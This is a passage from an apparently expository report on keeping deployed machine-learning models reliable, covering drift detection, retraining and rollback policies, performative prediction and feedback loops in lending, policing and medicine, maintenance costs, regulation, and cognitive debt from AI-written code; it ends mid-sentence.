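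Comparing new inputs with old ones doesn't require labels. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common method, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of last year's applicants and 42% of this month's earn less than $40,000, the gap at that income is 12 percentage points. Khan and Sadaoui note that such methods can detect changes before accuracy suffers but are more prone to false alarms. In Ozechi's data, between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed significantly in each period. In a dataset with as many transactions as Ozechi's, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level, so the test flags most inputs without showing which changes matter.

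Error tracking is much less useful when labels arrive late. If the lender needs 18 months to learn how a loan turns out and borrowers start to behave differently in January, the monthly error rate won't begin to show the change until July of the following year, after the lender has made another 36,000 loans. The lender can watch for missed first payments in the meantime, but they are only a proxy for default. Louisiana counts returns to prison within five years, so in 2026 it can fully check TIGER only on people who left prison by 2021. Bad outcomes also tend to arrive first, as with the closed loans, so early error rates can mislead even when every label is correct.

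Organizations that rent a model from another company also have to watch for changes in the model itself. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, the same radiology exam twice, several months apart. Its answers differed on 25.5% of the questions. Some of that difference was probably ordinary randomness. Still, repeating a fixed set of questions is an easy way to check for changes, because the right answers are already known.

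### Retraining, recalibration, alerts and rollback

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks people, so it won't help if the ranking is now wrong. It suits label shift and needs fewer new cases than retraining. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on consumer loans made from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibration one. The fluctuation column shows how much AUROC and calibration error together changed from one year to the next.

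| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Yearly fluctuation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but less steady, probably because each correction also fitted the quirks of one year's loans. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, and it raised AUROC by more than half as much as yearly retraining did. Its advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds after seeing all nine years of data, and the differences in fluctuation are well within the margin of error. They also let each policy use the previous year's loans as if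 every outcome were already known, which a real lender could not do.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious procedure. The system retrains its model only if a detector reports a change, accuracy has clearly dropped, and at least 70% of the recent cases it would train on have labels. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model handles a fifth of the cases at first, then all of them. If it does worse than the old model, or the incoming data look corrupt, the system rolls back to the old one.

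A cautious retraining procedure, which waits for labels and tests the new model, was expected never to do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but in tests on 13 data streams it often did. When retraining counted no more heavily than one wrong prediction, a simple policy of retraining on a schedule or at every alarm did best on every stream. When it counted as heavily as 100 wrong predictions, the cautious procedure beat retraining at every alarm on five streams and scheduled retraining on six. When labels arrived 800 cases late, the procedure took about 6,400 cases to get them and test the new model, so the system could never catch up if the world changed more often than that.

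Retraining can make matters worse if the data are faulty. Suppose a software update puts applicants' monthly income in the field for annual income. Applicants then appear much poorer than they are, and the model's errors rise, although borrowers haven't changed. A model retrained on these records would learn that people with tiny incomes usually repay. Once the field was fixed, the retrained model would approve applicants who really were that poor. The lender should have someone fix the field and, if it has already retrained the model, restore the earlier version.

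When Sadeghian and colleagues simulated corrupted inputs, plain retraining again beat their procedure. But once the corruption began, it lasted until the end of the data, so the experiment doesn't test the most worrying case, in which inputs are repaired after a model has adapted to the corruption. Retraining only on closed loans is another hazard, because a model could learn a default rate of 29% when the true rate is 16%. Guan and colleagues also warn that an updated model can lose its ability to recognize rare diseases.

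### Whether a theory warns of its own failure

If Zittrain is right to worry about how unexplained systems behave in unusual situations, people who know why an input predicts an outcome should be better at foreseeing when it will stop doing so.

Several of these cases support him. Anyone who knew that the suicide models counted diagnosis codes could expect trouble when hospitals changed the codes, and the government had announced the date more than a year ahead. Google could have been expected to miss a spring outbreak by anyone who knew that some of its searches were correlated only with winter. Doctors could have warned Epic that an order for antibiotics shows that a colleague already suspects an infection.

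But the engineers at Google also had a good theory, that people with flu search for their symptoms. The theory was about sick people, and if Lazer's team was right, the later trouble came largely from the search engine. A prediction usually depends on several causes, and understanding one of them doesn't help anyone foresee changes in the others. Economists know why heavy debts lead to default, but they can't work out next year's default rate from that. Doctors couldn't have predicted from their knowledge of sepsis that a pandemic would begin in 2020, although they could have said in advance that a new infection would set off more alerts.

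The best evidence against Zittrain is the forecast that beat Google by using official figures from three weeks earlier. It had no theory of why people catch flu, but it worked because it was corrected with new figures every week. When outcomes arrive that quickly, frequent correction can largely substitute for the explanation he wants, but a parole board that waits five years to learn outcomes can't rely on it. If the board knew why a past revocation predicts a return to prison, it would at least know what to watch in the meantime, such as stricter parole officers or a shortage of housing.

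## Predictions that change what they predict

Some changes happen because people act on a model's predictions, unlike new diagnosis codes and the pandemic, which would have arrived whether or not hospitals used models. A score leads to a decision, the decision changes what people do or what officials record, and the results become training data for the next model.

In another example with invented figures, a lender has 200 borrowers. Half have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk. The lender's model can't tell them apart, so it predicts the average, 6%, for everyone, and the lender sets its interest rate to match. Safe borrowers can find cheaper loans elsewhere, and half of them leave. The default rate among the remaining 150 people is 7.3%. The lender retrains its model and raises the rate, and the other 50 safe borrowers leave too. The next model predicts 10%, which is exactly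 right for the borrowers who remain. New records can't lower that prediction, because they no longer include the safe borrowers. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market of this kind.

A higher rate can also push a borrower into default by making the payments bigger. And a decision can change the records without changing the behavior being recorded. If parole officers watched people with high TIGER scores more closely, they would record more violations, which would raise those people's later scores.

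### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary theory assumes that the cases a model is used on come from a fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the distribution depend on the model in use. For a model with weights $\theta$, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises once people act on its predictions. Prediction is performative when $D(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$.

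Suppose a company forecasts the weekly sales of a product, in thousands. A higher forecast leads it to advertise more, so sales average 10 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is zero, sales average 10. The company retrains and predicts 10, and sales rise to 15. It predicts 15, and sales rise to 17.5. Each round halves the distance to 20, where the forecast matches the sales it produces. If sales instead averaged 10 plus 1.2 times the forecast, they would go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing.

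Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the weights. The loss must curve upwards around its lowest point, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply. The slope of the loss must also change gradually as the data or the weights change, and $\beta$ limits how fast. The condition means that the data must not react too strongly to a change in the model. For squared error $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so retraining is sure to converge when the effect is one half, but not when it is 1.2. Beyond the limit, retraining can fail to converge, though it doesn't always. Neural network losses usually lack the required curvature, so this theorem doesn't cover them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves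 convergence for a broad class of methods that keep updating as data arrive.

A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself. An optimal model has the lowest error of all once its own effect counts:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(Z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

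The sales forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, but the two can differ. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with firms in place of their biased coin, there are equal numbers of weak and strong firms, of which 70% and 30% would fail if nobody forecast anything. Banks act on the forecasts, so the failure rate moves 2 points up or down for every 10 points a forecast is above or below 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both forecasts come true. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its forecasts are nearly 7 points out, yet its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model, because more extreme failure rates are easier to predict. Its forecasts reduce the error by causing a few more weak firms to fail. "Optimal" refers only to the model's error, and a regulator who cared about the firms would want neither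 model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in an overview also called *Performative Prediction*, call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to learning. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a constructed example in which the influence is stronger but still meets the convergence condition, and retraining settles on the model with the highest error.

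Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast must come true as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. They were right, but retraining may not find that forecast. Suppose a road has 30-minute delays when an app predicts none, and each predicted minute persuades enough drivers to go elsewhere to cut the delay by 1.2 minutes. After observing the 30-minute delay, the app predicts 30 minutes, the delay disappears, and the app goes back to predicting none. A forecast of about 13.6 minutes would come true, but the app keeps alternating between 0 and 30. If it moved only halfway towards each new measurement, it would predict 15, 13.5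 and then 13.65 minutes, and soon settle near 13.6.

### Two booksellers

The same arithmetic explains why the price of the used book about flies in Zittrain's example kept rising. Each round of updates multiplied both sellers' prices by more than 1, so the prices moved further from zero, the only level that satisfied both rules.

Each rule was reasonable on its own. Eisen, the biologist who worked out the rules, guessed that the seller who always charged slightly less had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest. The other probably had no copy and planned to buy its rival's if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin. If that margin had been 0.1% instead of 27%, both prices would have fallen slightly each round, drifting towards zero. Neither seller could have worked out from its own rule whether prices would rise or fall, because that depended on both rules together. A price ceiling in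 either program would have stopped the climb, even if its owner had never heard of the other seller.

### Changing the input without changing the outcome

People also react to a model by changing what it measures. An applicant might open an extra bank account or reword a CV to get a better score. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this as a game in which a lender chooses a rule, then each applicant changes their inputs if doing so leaves them better off overall. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues simulate with credit data, applicants shift each input they can change in proportion to its weight, so those with the largest weights become the most distorted.

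The harm this does depends on why the input predicted the outcome. Suppose 500 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have two bank accounts and default 5% of the time, while the other 500 have one account and default 15% of the time. The lender starts to require two accounts, and 400 of the applicants with one account open a second, which doesn't help them repay. The 900 applicants who now qualify default 9.4% of the time.

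Now suppose that the lender had found the same two default rates for people with light and heavy debts, and that the debts caused the difference. If 400 people pay down their debts to qualify, their risk falls to 5%. The default rate among all 900 who qualify then matches the model's prediction, and the lender has made its customers safer. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls the first response gaming and the second improvement.

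An input that causes the outcome is therefore harder to game than one that is only correlated with it, but people can still game it. For example, a borrower could pay off a credit card with an unreported loan from a brother, which would lower the debt on their credit file but not the total they owe. An input that doesn't cause the outcome can also keep predicting it if the input is hard to fake.

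Secrecy makes rules harder to game, and lenders often give that as a reason for not publishing theirs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested the effect of disclosure in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, as some lenders there do. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw the formula, with sliders to try out different numbers of calls and texts. Showing people the formula worsened the predictions of standard models by 23% on average.

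The researchers also paid people to change single behaviors, to learn how hard each one was to fake. They estimate that faking a given number of outgoing calls is about fourteen times as hard as faking the same number of texts. They then trained a rule to account for cheating by giving less weight to behaviors that were easy to fake. Disclosing that rule reduced its performance by only about 8%. In an appendix to a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), they calculate that this protection adds only a cent to the typical error in predicting income when the rules stay secret ($3.58, compared with $3.57 for the standard rule). Once people can see the rules, the typical error is $3.59 for the protected rule and $3.88 for the standard one. But the stakes were only a few dollars a week, and people might try much harder to fake their behavior to get a mortgage.

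### Cover letters after language models

Lending appears in nearly every paper on performative prediction, usually as a hypothetical or a simulation. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), this is because public credit datasets record what happened under one fixed acceptance rule, so they can't show how borrowers would respond to another. An experiment on long-term harm would also require a lender to use rules it expected to hurt people. Nobody can therefore say whether a typical lender is near the point where retraining no longer leads to a stable model.

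Better evidence about gaming comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a short cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models became common, workers who put effort into tailoring their letter to the job were more likely to complete it successfully. A letter one standard deviation more tailored than average helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Tailoring had never caused good work, but it had been a useful sign of it because it was tedious to do, and language models made it easy.

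Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the website's letter-writing tool, launched in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. About 65% of those workers tried it. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarize past jobs on the site and are harder to fake, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. This probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

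The two studies differ on how much damage followed. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers there hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues examined actual outcomes in the five months after the launch and found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. This may be partly because letters kept some of their value and employers found a substitute. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else visible about a worker, including reputation, accounts for only about 3% of the differences in ability, which would make it a poor substitute. Five months may also be too short to see an effect, and Cui and colleagues call their result preliminary. In both studies, people made the predictions and a new tool made the letters easy to write, so neither study measures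 how a model's own predictions change its data.

### Patrols and arrest records

If police patrol where their records show crime, they will find more crime there and record it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer who covers two neighborhoods and an urn that holds a ball for each past crime, red for one neighborhood and black for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it and visits the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

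Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first neighborhood and 11% in the second. A fair split would give the second about 52% of the visits. In the model, its share approaches 100%, because its slightly higher crime rate adds slightly more balls to the urn, which lead to more visits and so more balls. If the crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and further patrolling doesn't correct it.

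Real police forces also get reports from residents, who call whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports greatly reduce the distortion when crime rates are close. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second neighborhood 53.6% of visits, barely above its fair share. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it gets 73%, compared with a fair share of 67%. So the extreme result depends on using only crimes that officers discover themselves, which is most realistic for drug offenses. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied those offenses in a well-known simulation of Oakland, in which PredPol, a commercial program, kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods. Ensign and colleagues can also remove the loop by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places that officers visit often.

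*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomized trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This is good evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts in the short run. But the analysts also worked from crime records, and the trial did not follow where patrols ended up after years of retraining, which is what the urn model describes.

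*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with traditional "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the loop sent too many officers to White neighborhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. This is consistent with the urn model, in which the initial records help determine which neighborhood attracts the patrols. All of these loops are simulated, and patrols may also deter crime, which would tend to lower recorded crime where officers patrol.

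### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People often want a prediction to change the outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of an employment office that sends people to a training course if a model predicts they will be unemployed for a long time. If the course works, they find jobs sooner and the prediction looks wrong.

Suppose a model says that 100 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and both figures are correct. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves the risk. Fifteen of them now have heart attacks instead of 30. The model appears to predict twice as many as occur, and its AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off. If the hospital instead retrained it on the new records, the model would rate the first group at 15%. Doctors who treat only patients above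 20% would then stop the drug, and heart attacks would return to 30. Like the traffic app, the model would swing back and forth. (It would also repeat the asthma mistake, by taking the result of good care for low risk.)

The reverse, a self-fulfilling prediction, is more dangerous because nobody gets a warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients whom a model predicts will die soon. These patients have fast-growing tumors and benefit most from the treatment. Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survive with it and 25% without. When the hospital withdraws treatment from the second group, 15 more of every 100 patients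 in that group die within six months. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.73, because its predictions now separate survivors from the others more clearly.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no input. They also show that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nothing for the patients. For example, if 30% of the first group had heart attacks before the drug and 30% still do, the drug isn't working.

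Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether such a model helps. A hospital has to compare what happens to similar patients with and without the prediction, for example by showing the score to randomly chosen doctors and withholding it from others. The hospital can run this experiment without knowing how the model works, but it must do so before every doctor relies on the score.

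## What it costs to keep an unexplained model working

It takes months of staff time to test whether a score helps by withholding it from some doctors, and this is one of many checks that somebody has to pay for after installing a model. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain.

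### Why small changes are expensive

Engineers usually divide a program into parts that they can change separately. A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how it uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a lender's model uses both the income stated on the application form and an outside company's estimate of it. The two nearly always agree, so training splits the weight between them. If the lender stops buying the estimates, it has to retrain the model. The weight on the stated income will rise, the weights on related inputs such as time in current job may also change, and the old cut-off for approving loans may no longer suit the new scores, so the lender has to test the whole model again.

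Making a model's input data more accurate can make its decisions worse. Suppose the company's income estimates were always 10% too low, and the model had learned to accept people with estimates above $36,000, who really earned more than $40,000. When the company corrects its estimates, the model starts accepting people who earn between $36,000 and $40,000, even though the lender has changed nothing.

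Other teams can also start using a model's output without its owners knowing. If the lender saves its risk scores in a shared file, the marketing department may use them to decide who gets offers. Retraining the model then changes who gets offers, which changes who applies for the next loans. Sculley's team recommends restricting access to the output, because engineers with a deadline will use whatever is convenient.

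Standard tools can list the other code a program depends on, but in 2015 few tools did the same for data. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the hypothetical example of a shop that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. The shop could have found the problem by retraining the model with each input left out in turn, but a model with 200 inputs would need 200 rounds of training.

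Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure any of these costs. Later interviews mostly support their account. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and others at Google reported that 92% of the 53 AI practitioners they interviewed had seen problems in their data cause trouble later in a project. Shreya Shankar and three co-authors interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2022 and found that teams often coped without diagnosing the model, by retraining frequently, adding rules by hand and keeping an older or simpler model ready as a replacement. These methods make upkeep more manageable than the 2015 paper might suggest, at least where teams soon learn whether the model's predictions were right.

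Many of these costs have little to do with whether anyone understands the model. Sculley's team writes that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of that code. Their most expensive example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012, apparently because of obsolete code that people had written and could read.

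A full explanation of its model would reduce some of a lender's costs but not others. The lender would still need servers, reliable data and someone to notice when a field contains the wrong numbers. But it would spend less time diagnosing failures, and it would know better what to monitor and which changes call for a new test. One problem on the paper's list, a model's reliance on shortcuts, is clearly a cost of not understanding the model.

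### The Penn algorithm

A model at the University of Pennsylvania estimates before each appointment how likely a cancer patient is to die within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, the doctor gets a prompt to discuss the patient's wishes for treatment and the end of life. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (January 2025).

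The underlying research suggests the damage was greater. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. The share that the model flagged as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, which is probably the source of the 7 points. But among patients who died within 180 days, the share flagged fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. According to the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly, so a hospital that monitored only those measures could have missed the problem.

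Missing laboratory tests explain part of the drop in average predicted risk. Patients with no recent tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for everyone else. A lack of tests may normally mean that doctors see little cause for concern, but in 2020 it could also mean that a patient was avoiding the hospital. The share of appointments without recent tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. If the average score in each group had stayed the same, that change alone would have lowered the average prediction by 0.8 percentage points, more than a third of the 2.2-point drop.

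Anyone who knew that the model treated missing tests as good news could have foreseen this when the lockdowns began. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt conversations that patients needed, possibly including some that would have prevented pointless chemotherapy. Patients bore the consequences of these failures, which happened partly because the model was not understood.

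A model that the Veterans Health Administration uses across the United States has raised more false alarms over time. Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network that the share of its high-risk flags that proved correct had fallen by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 extra false positives by 2021.

### Whether hospitals can afford the checking

Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, told an agency panel that he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models had taken 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

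One person could work those 115 hours in three weeks. At that rate, auditing 100 models a year would take about three full-time employees. A large hospital could probably pay for that, if it could find the people, but a small rural one might not. The long delay may be a bigger problem, because the patients or the model can change before the audit ends.

Validation takes much longer when experts first have to define a good answer. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes tests of an agent inside a patient-record system. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 823 test cases, and computing cost $25,334. Each new version adds only about $3,600 in computing because the team can reuse the clinicians' scoring guides.

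*FLARE* (2026) estimates that a hospital would spend about 188,000 Canadian dollars a year to run one system that it maintains itself. Cloud computing makes up about 97,000 dollars of that, and a full-time engineer makes up 92,000. The estimate assumes one engineer for the one system, and a hospital that had the same person look after five models would pay much less for each.

The price of a purchased tool can also leave out the staff needed to support it. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave a note-taking assistant to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. Ten people handled installation, training and support. If each cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), the team would add about $400 a year per clinician.

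Some checks are becoming cheap. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to test how well a medical model copes with simulated changes in its data. An audit takes five to ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents. It can reveal a weakness before a hospital installs the model, but the hospital still has to find out whether its own patients have changed and decide what to do about it.

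The benefits can also be large. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews a study of three Taiwanese hospitals where a language model drafts nurses' handover notes. The model saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to operate, or roughly $2 to $5 per hour saved. Those hours save money only if the hospitals can cut overtime or use the time for other work, and the operating cost doesn't include all the staff time spent on oversight.

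Few economic evaluations of AI count all the costs. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 such evaluations, in which 28% reported the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* warns that standard evaluations often omit the costs of retraining and monitoring, which can make the returns look better than they are.

### Who pays

| Cost | Who usually pays | Public evidence on its size |
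|---|---|---|
| Validation at each site | The deployer | Hours from a few hospitals |
| Monitoring and retraining | The deployer for its own models; the maker and the deployer for purchased ones | Modeled budgets and single cases |
| Human review | The deployer's staff | Counts of corrections, but rarely the time they took |
| Incident response | The deployer, and anyone harmed before it notices | Single cases |
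| Legal explanation | The deployer, or a person who has to sue for an explanation | No good figures |
| Insurance | The deployer | No good figures |

Responsibility for monitoring is often unclear. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum", in which monitoring was fragmented, inconsistent and undervalued. But monitoring can help quickly. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after someone changed a template. Staff noticed because they were monitoring the notes. It was an ordinary software problem, which they fixed by redesigning the template and giving users more training, without needing to understand the model's weights.

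Lenders have to pay for the systems that generate the reasons they give refused borrowers, but a person who wants a fuller explanation may have to go to court, as the Austrian phone customer did. Insurance may not cover a deployer's losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

A deployer saves money by not checking a model, but the model's mistakes harm the people it is used to assess. Patients miss conversations, prisoners miss hearings and borrowers pay too much interest. These harms don't appear in the deployer's accounts, so it has less reason to look for them.

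### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, started buying and reselling homes in 2018 and relied on models to forecast their prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the home-buying business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It had just written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying segment lost $881 million before tax that year, according to Zillow's annual accounts.

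Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. But the Wall Street Journal reported that managers, trying to catch up with Opendoor, a rival, had raised offers above the models' figures. A shortage of renovation workers also delayed sales while price growth slowed. Opendoor avoided a comparable write-down that autumn but lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, after the market turned. The models clearly contributed to Zillow's loss, but we can't tell from these accounts how much came from bad forecasts and how much from the decision to buy so many homes at such prices.

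A pricing model that is right on average can still lose money for a company that buys homes, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the homes the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by an average of $10,000 per home. A test on all homes would show no bias. The company could foresee this loss if it understood how sellers behave, even if it couldn't explain the model.

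### What the rules require

On April 17, 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, good practice includes validating a model (usually before its first use), comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough standing to get it changed. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

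The guidance doesn't require banks to know why a model works. Validation normally includes a check that the model's design is sound, but the agencies say that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the theory behind it. They also say that banks commonly keep a list of all the models they use. Such a list resembles Zittrain's balance sheet but isn't public.

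These expectations are limited. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, but KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about them.

The EU's AI Act puts more of the duty on makers. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people for credit, must plan how to collect and analyze data on its performance in use, and must report serious incidents. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must monitor its operation and tell the maker about risks. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 puts them off until December 2, 2027 at the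 latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

*Organizational mechanisms in digital public health transformation* notes that the US FDA manages updates to AI in medical devices through a "predetermined change control plan". The maker describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. This makes planned retraining cheaper, but the plan can only cover changes that the maker foresees. Monitoring after approval also remains patchy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

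### Code that its owners cannot explain

Zittrain could assume that somebody had written every line of a bank's old software for a reason, but language models now write code too. People can still read this code, unlike a network's weights, though perhaps nobody remembers why it works as it does.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". She describes students who built software quickly during a course but were stuck by the eighth week, when simple changes started to break things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code, but nobody could explain how the parts were supposed to fit together or why the team had made certain decisions. Storey points out that programmers have always used code they didn't fully understand, but the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

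Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, defines a similar debt as the share of a system's behavior that no maintainer can currently explain. In his hypothetical example, an engineer designed a check to stop a payment service from charging customers twice. The check recognizes a repeated payment by its key. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes, one of which gives every retry a new key. When customers complain about double charges, she relies on her perfect understanding of the old system and looks first at her check. The check still works exactly as she designed it, and the fault is in the new retry keys.

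Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way to help the team regain its understanding, since producing code now takes little effort. Ginac thinks regenerating code makes the debt worse, because people used to learn by working out the solution themselves. Storey's idea seems more likely to work if the team has to compare the two versions and explain the differences, but neither paper tests it.

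Few measurements of the problem exist. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, but 58 were articles by practitioners and only five were research preprints. One practitioner wrote that a ten-minute repair can turn into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The review doesn't estimate how often this happens, and people who have had trouble may be more likely to write about it.

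Tavantzis and colleagues cite a controlled study in which people guided by AI completed their programming tasks but were less able to explain what they had done. Ginac cites another in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library did worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Neither result shows what individuals' loss of understanding costs, over several years, a company that can also use AI to explain and repair the code.

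Ginac predicts that companies that rely more on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures than similar companies that rely on it less, even if they have no more defects. He expects engineers' scores on tests of how well they understand the system to explain the difference. Nobody has yet run the study he proposes to check this.

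## Methods for finding out what a model relies on

A lender that wants to reduce its intellectual debt must first find out what its model relies on. It can choose a model simple enough to read, calculate explanations for a complicated one, change the inputs and see how the output changes, or study the activity inside a neural network.

### Models simple enough to read

The lender's three-line scorecard is about as readable as a model can be. An additive model is more flexible, because it replaces the fixed points for each input with a curve:

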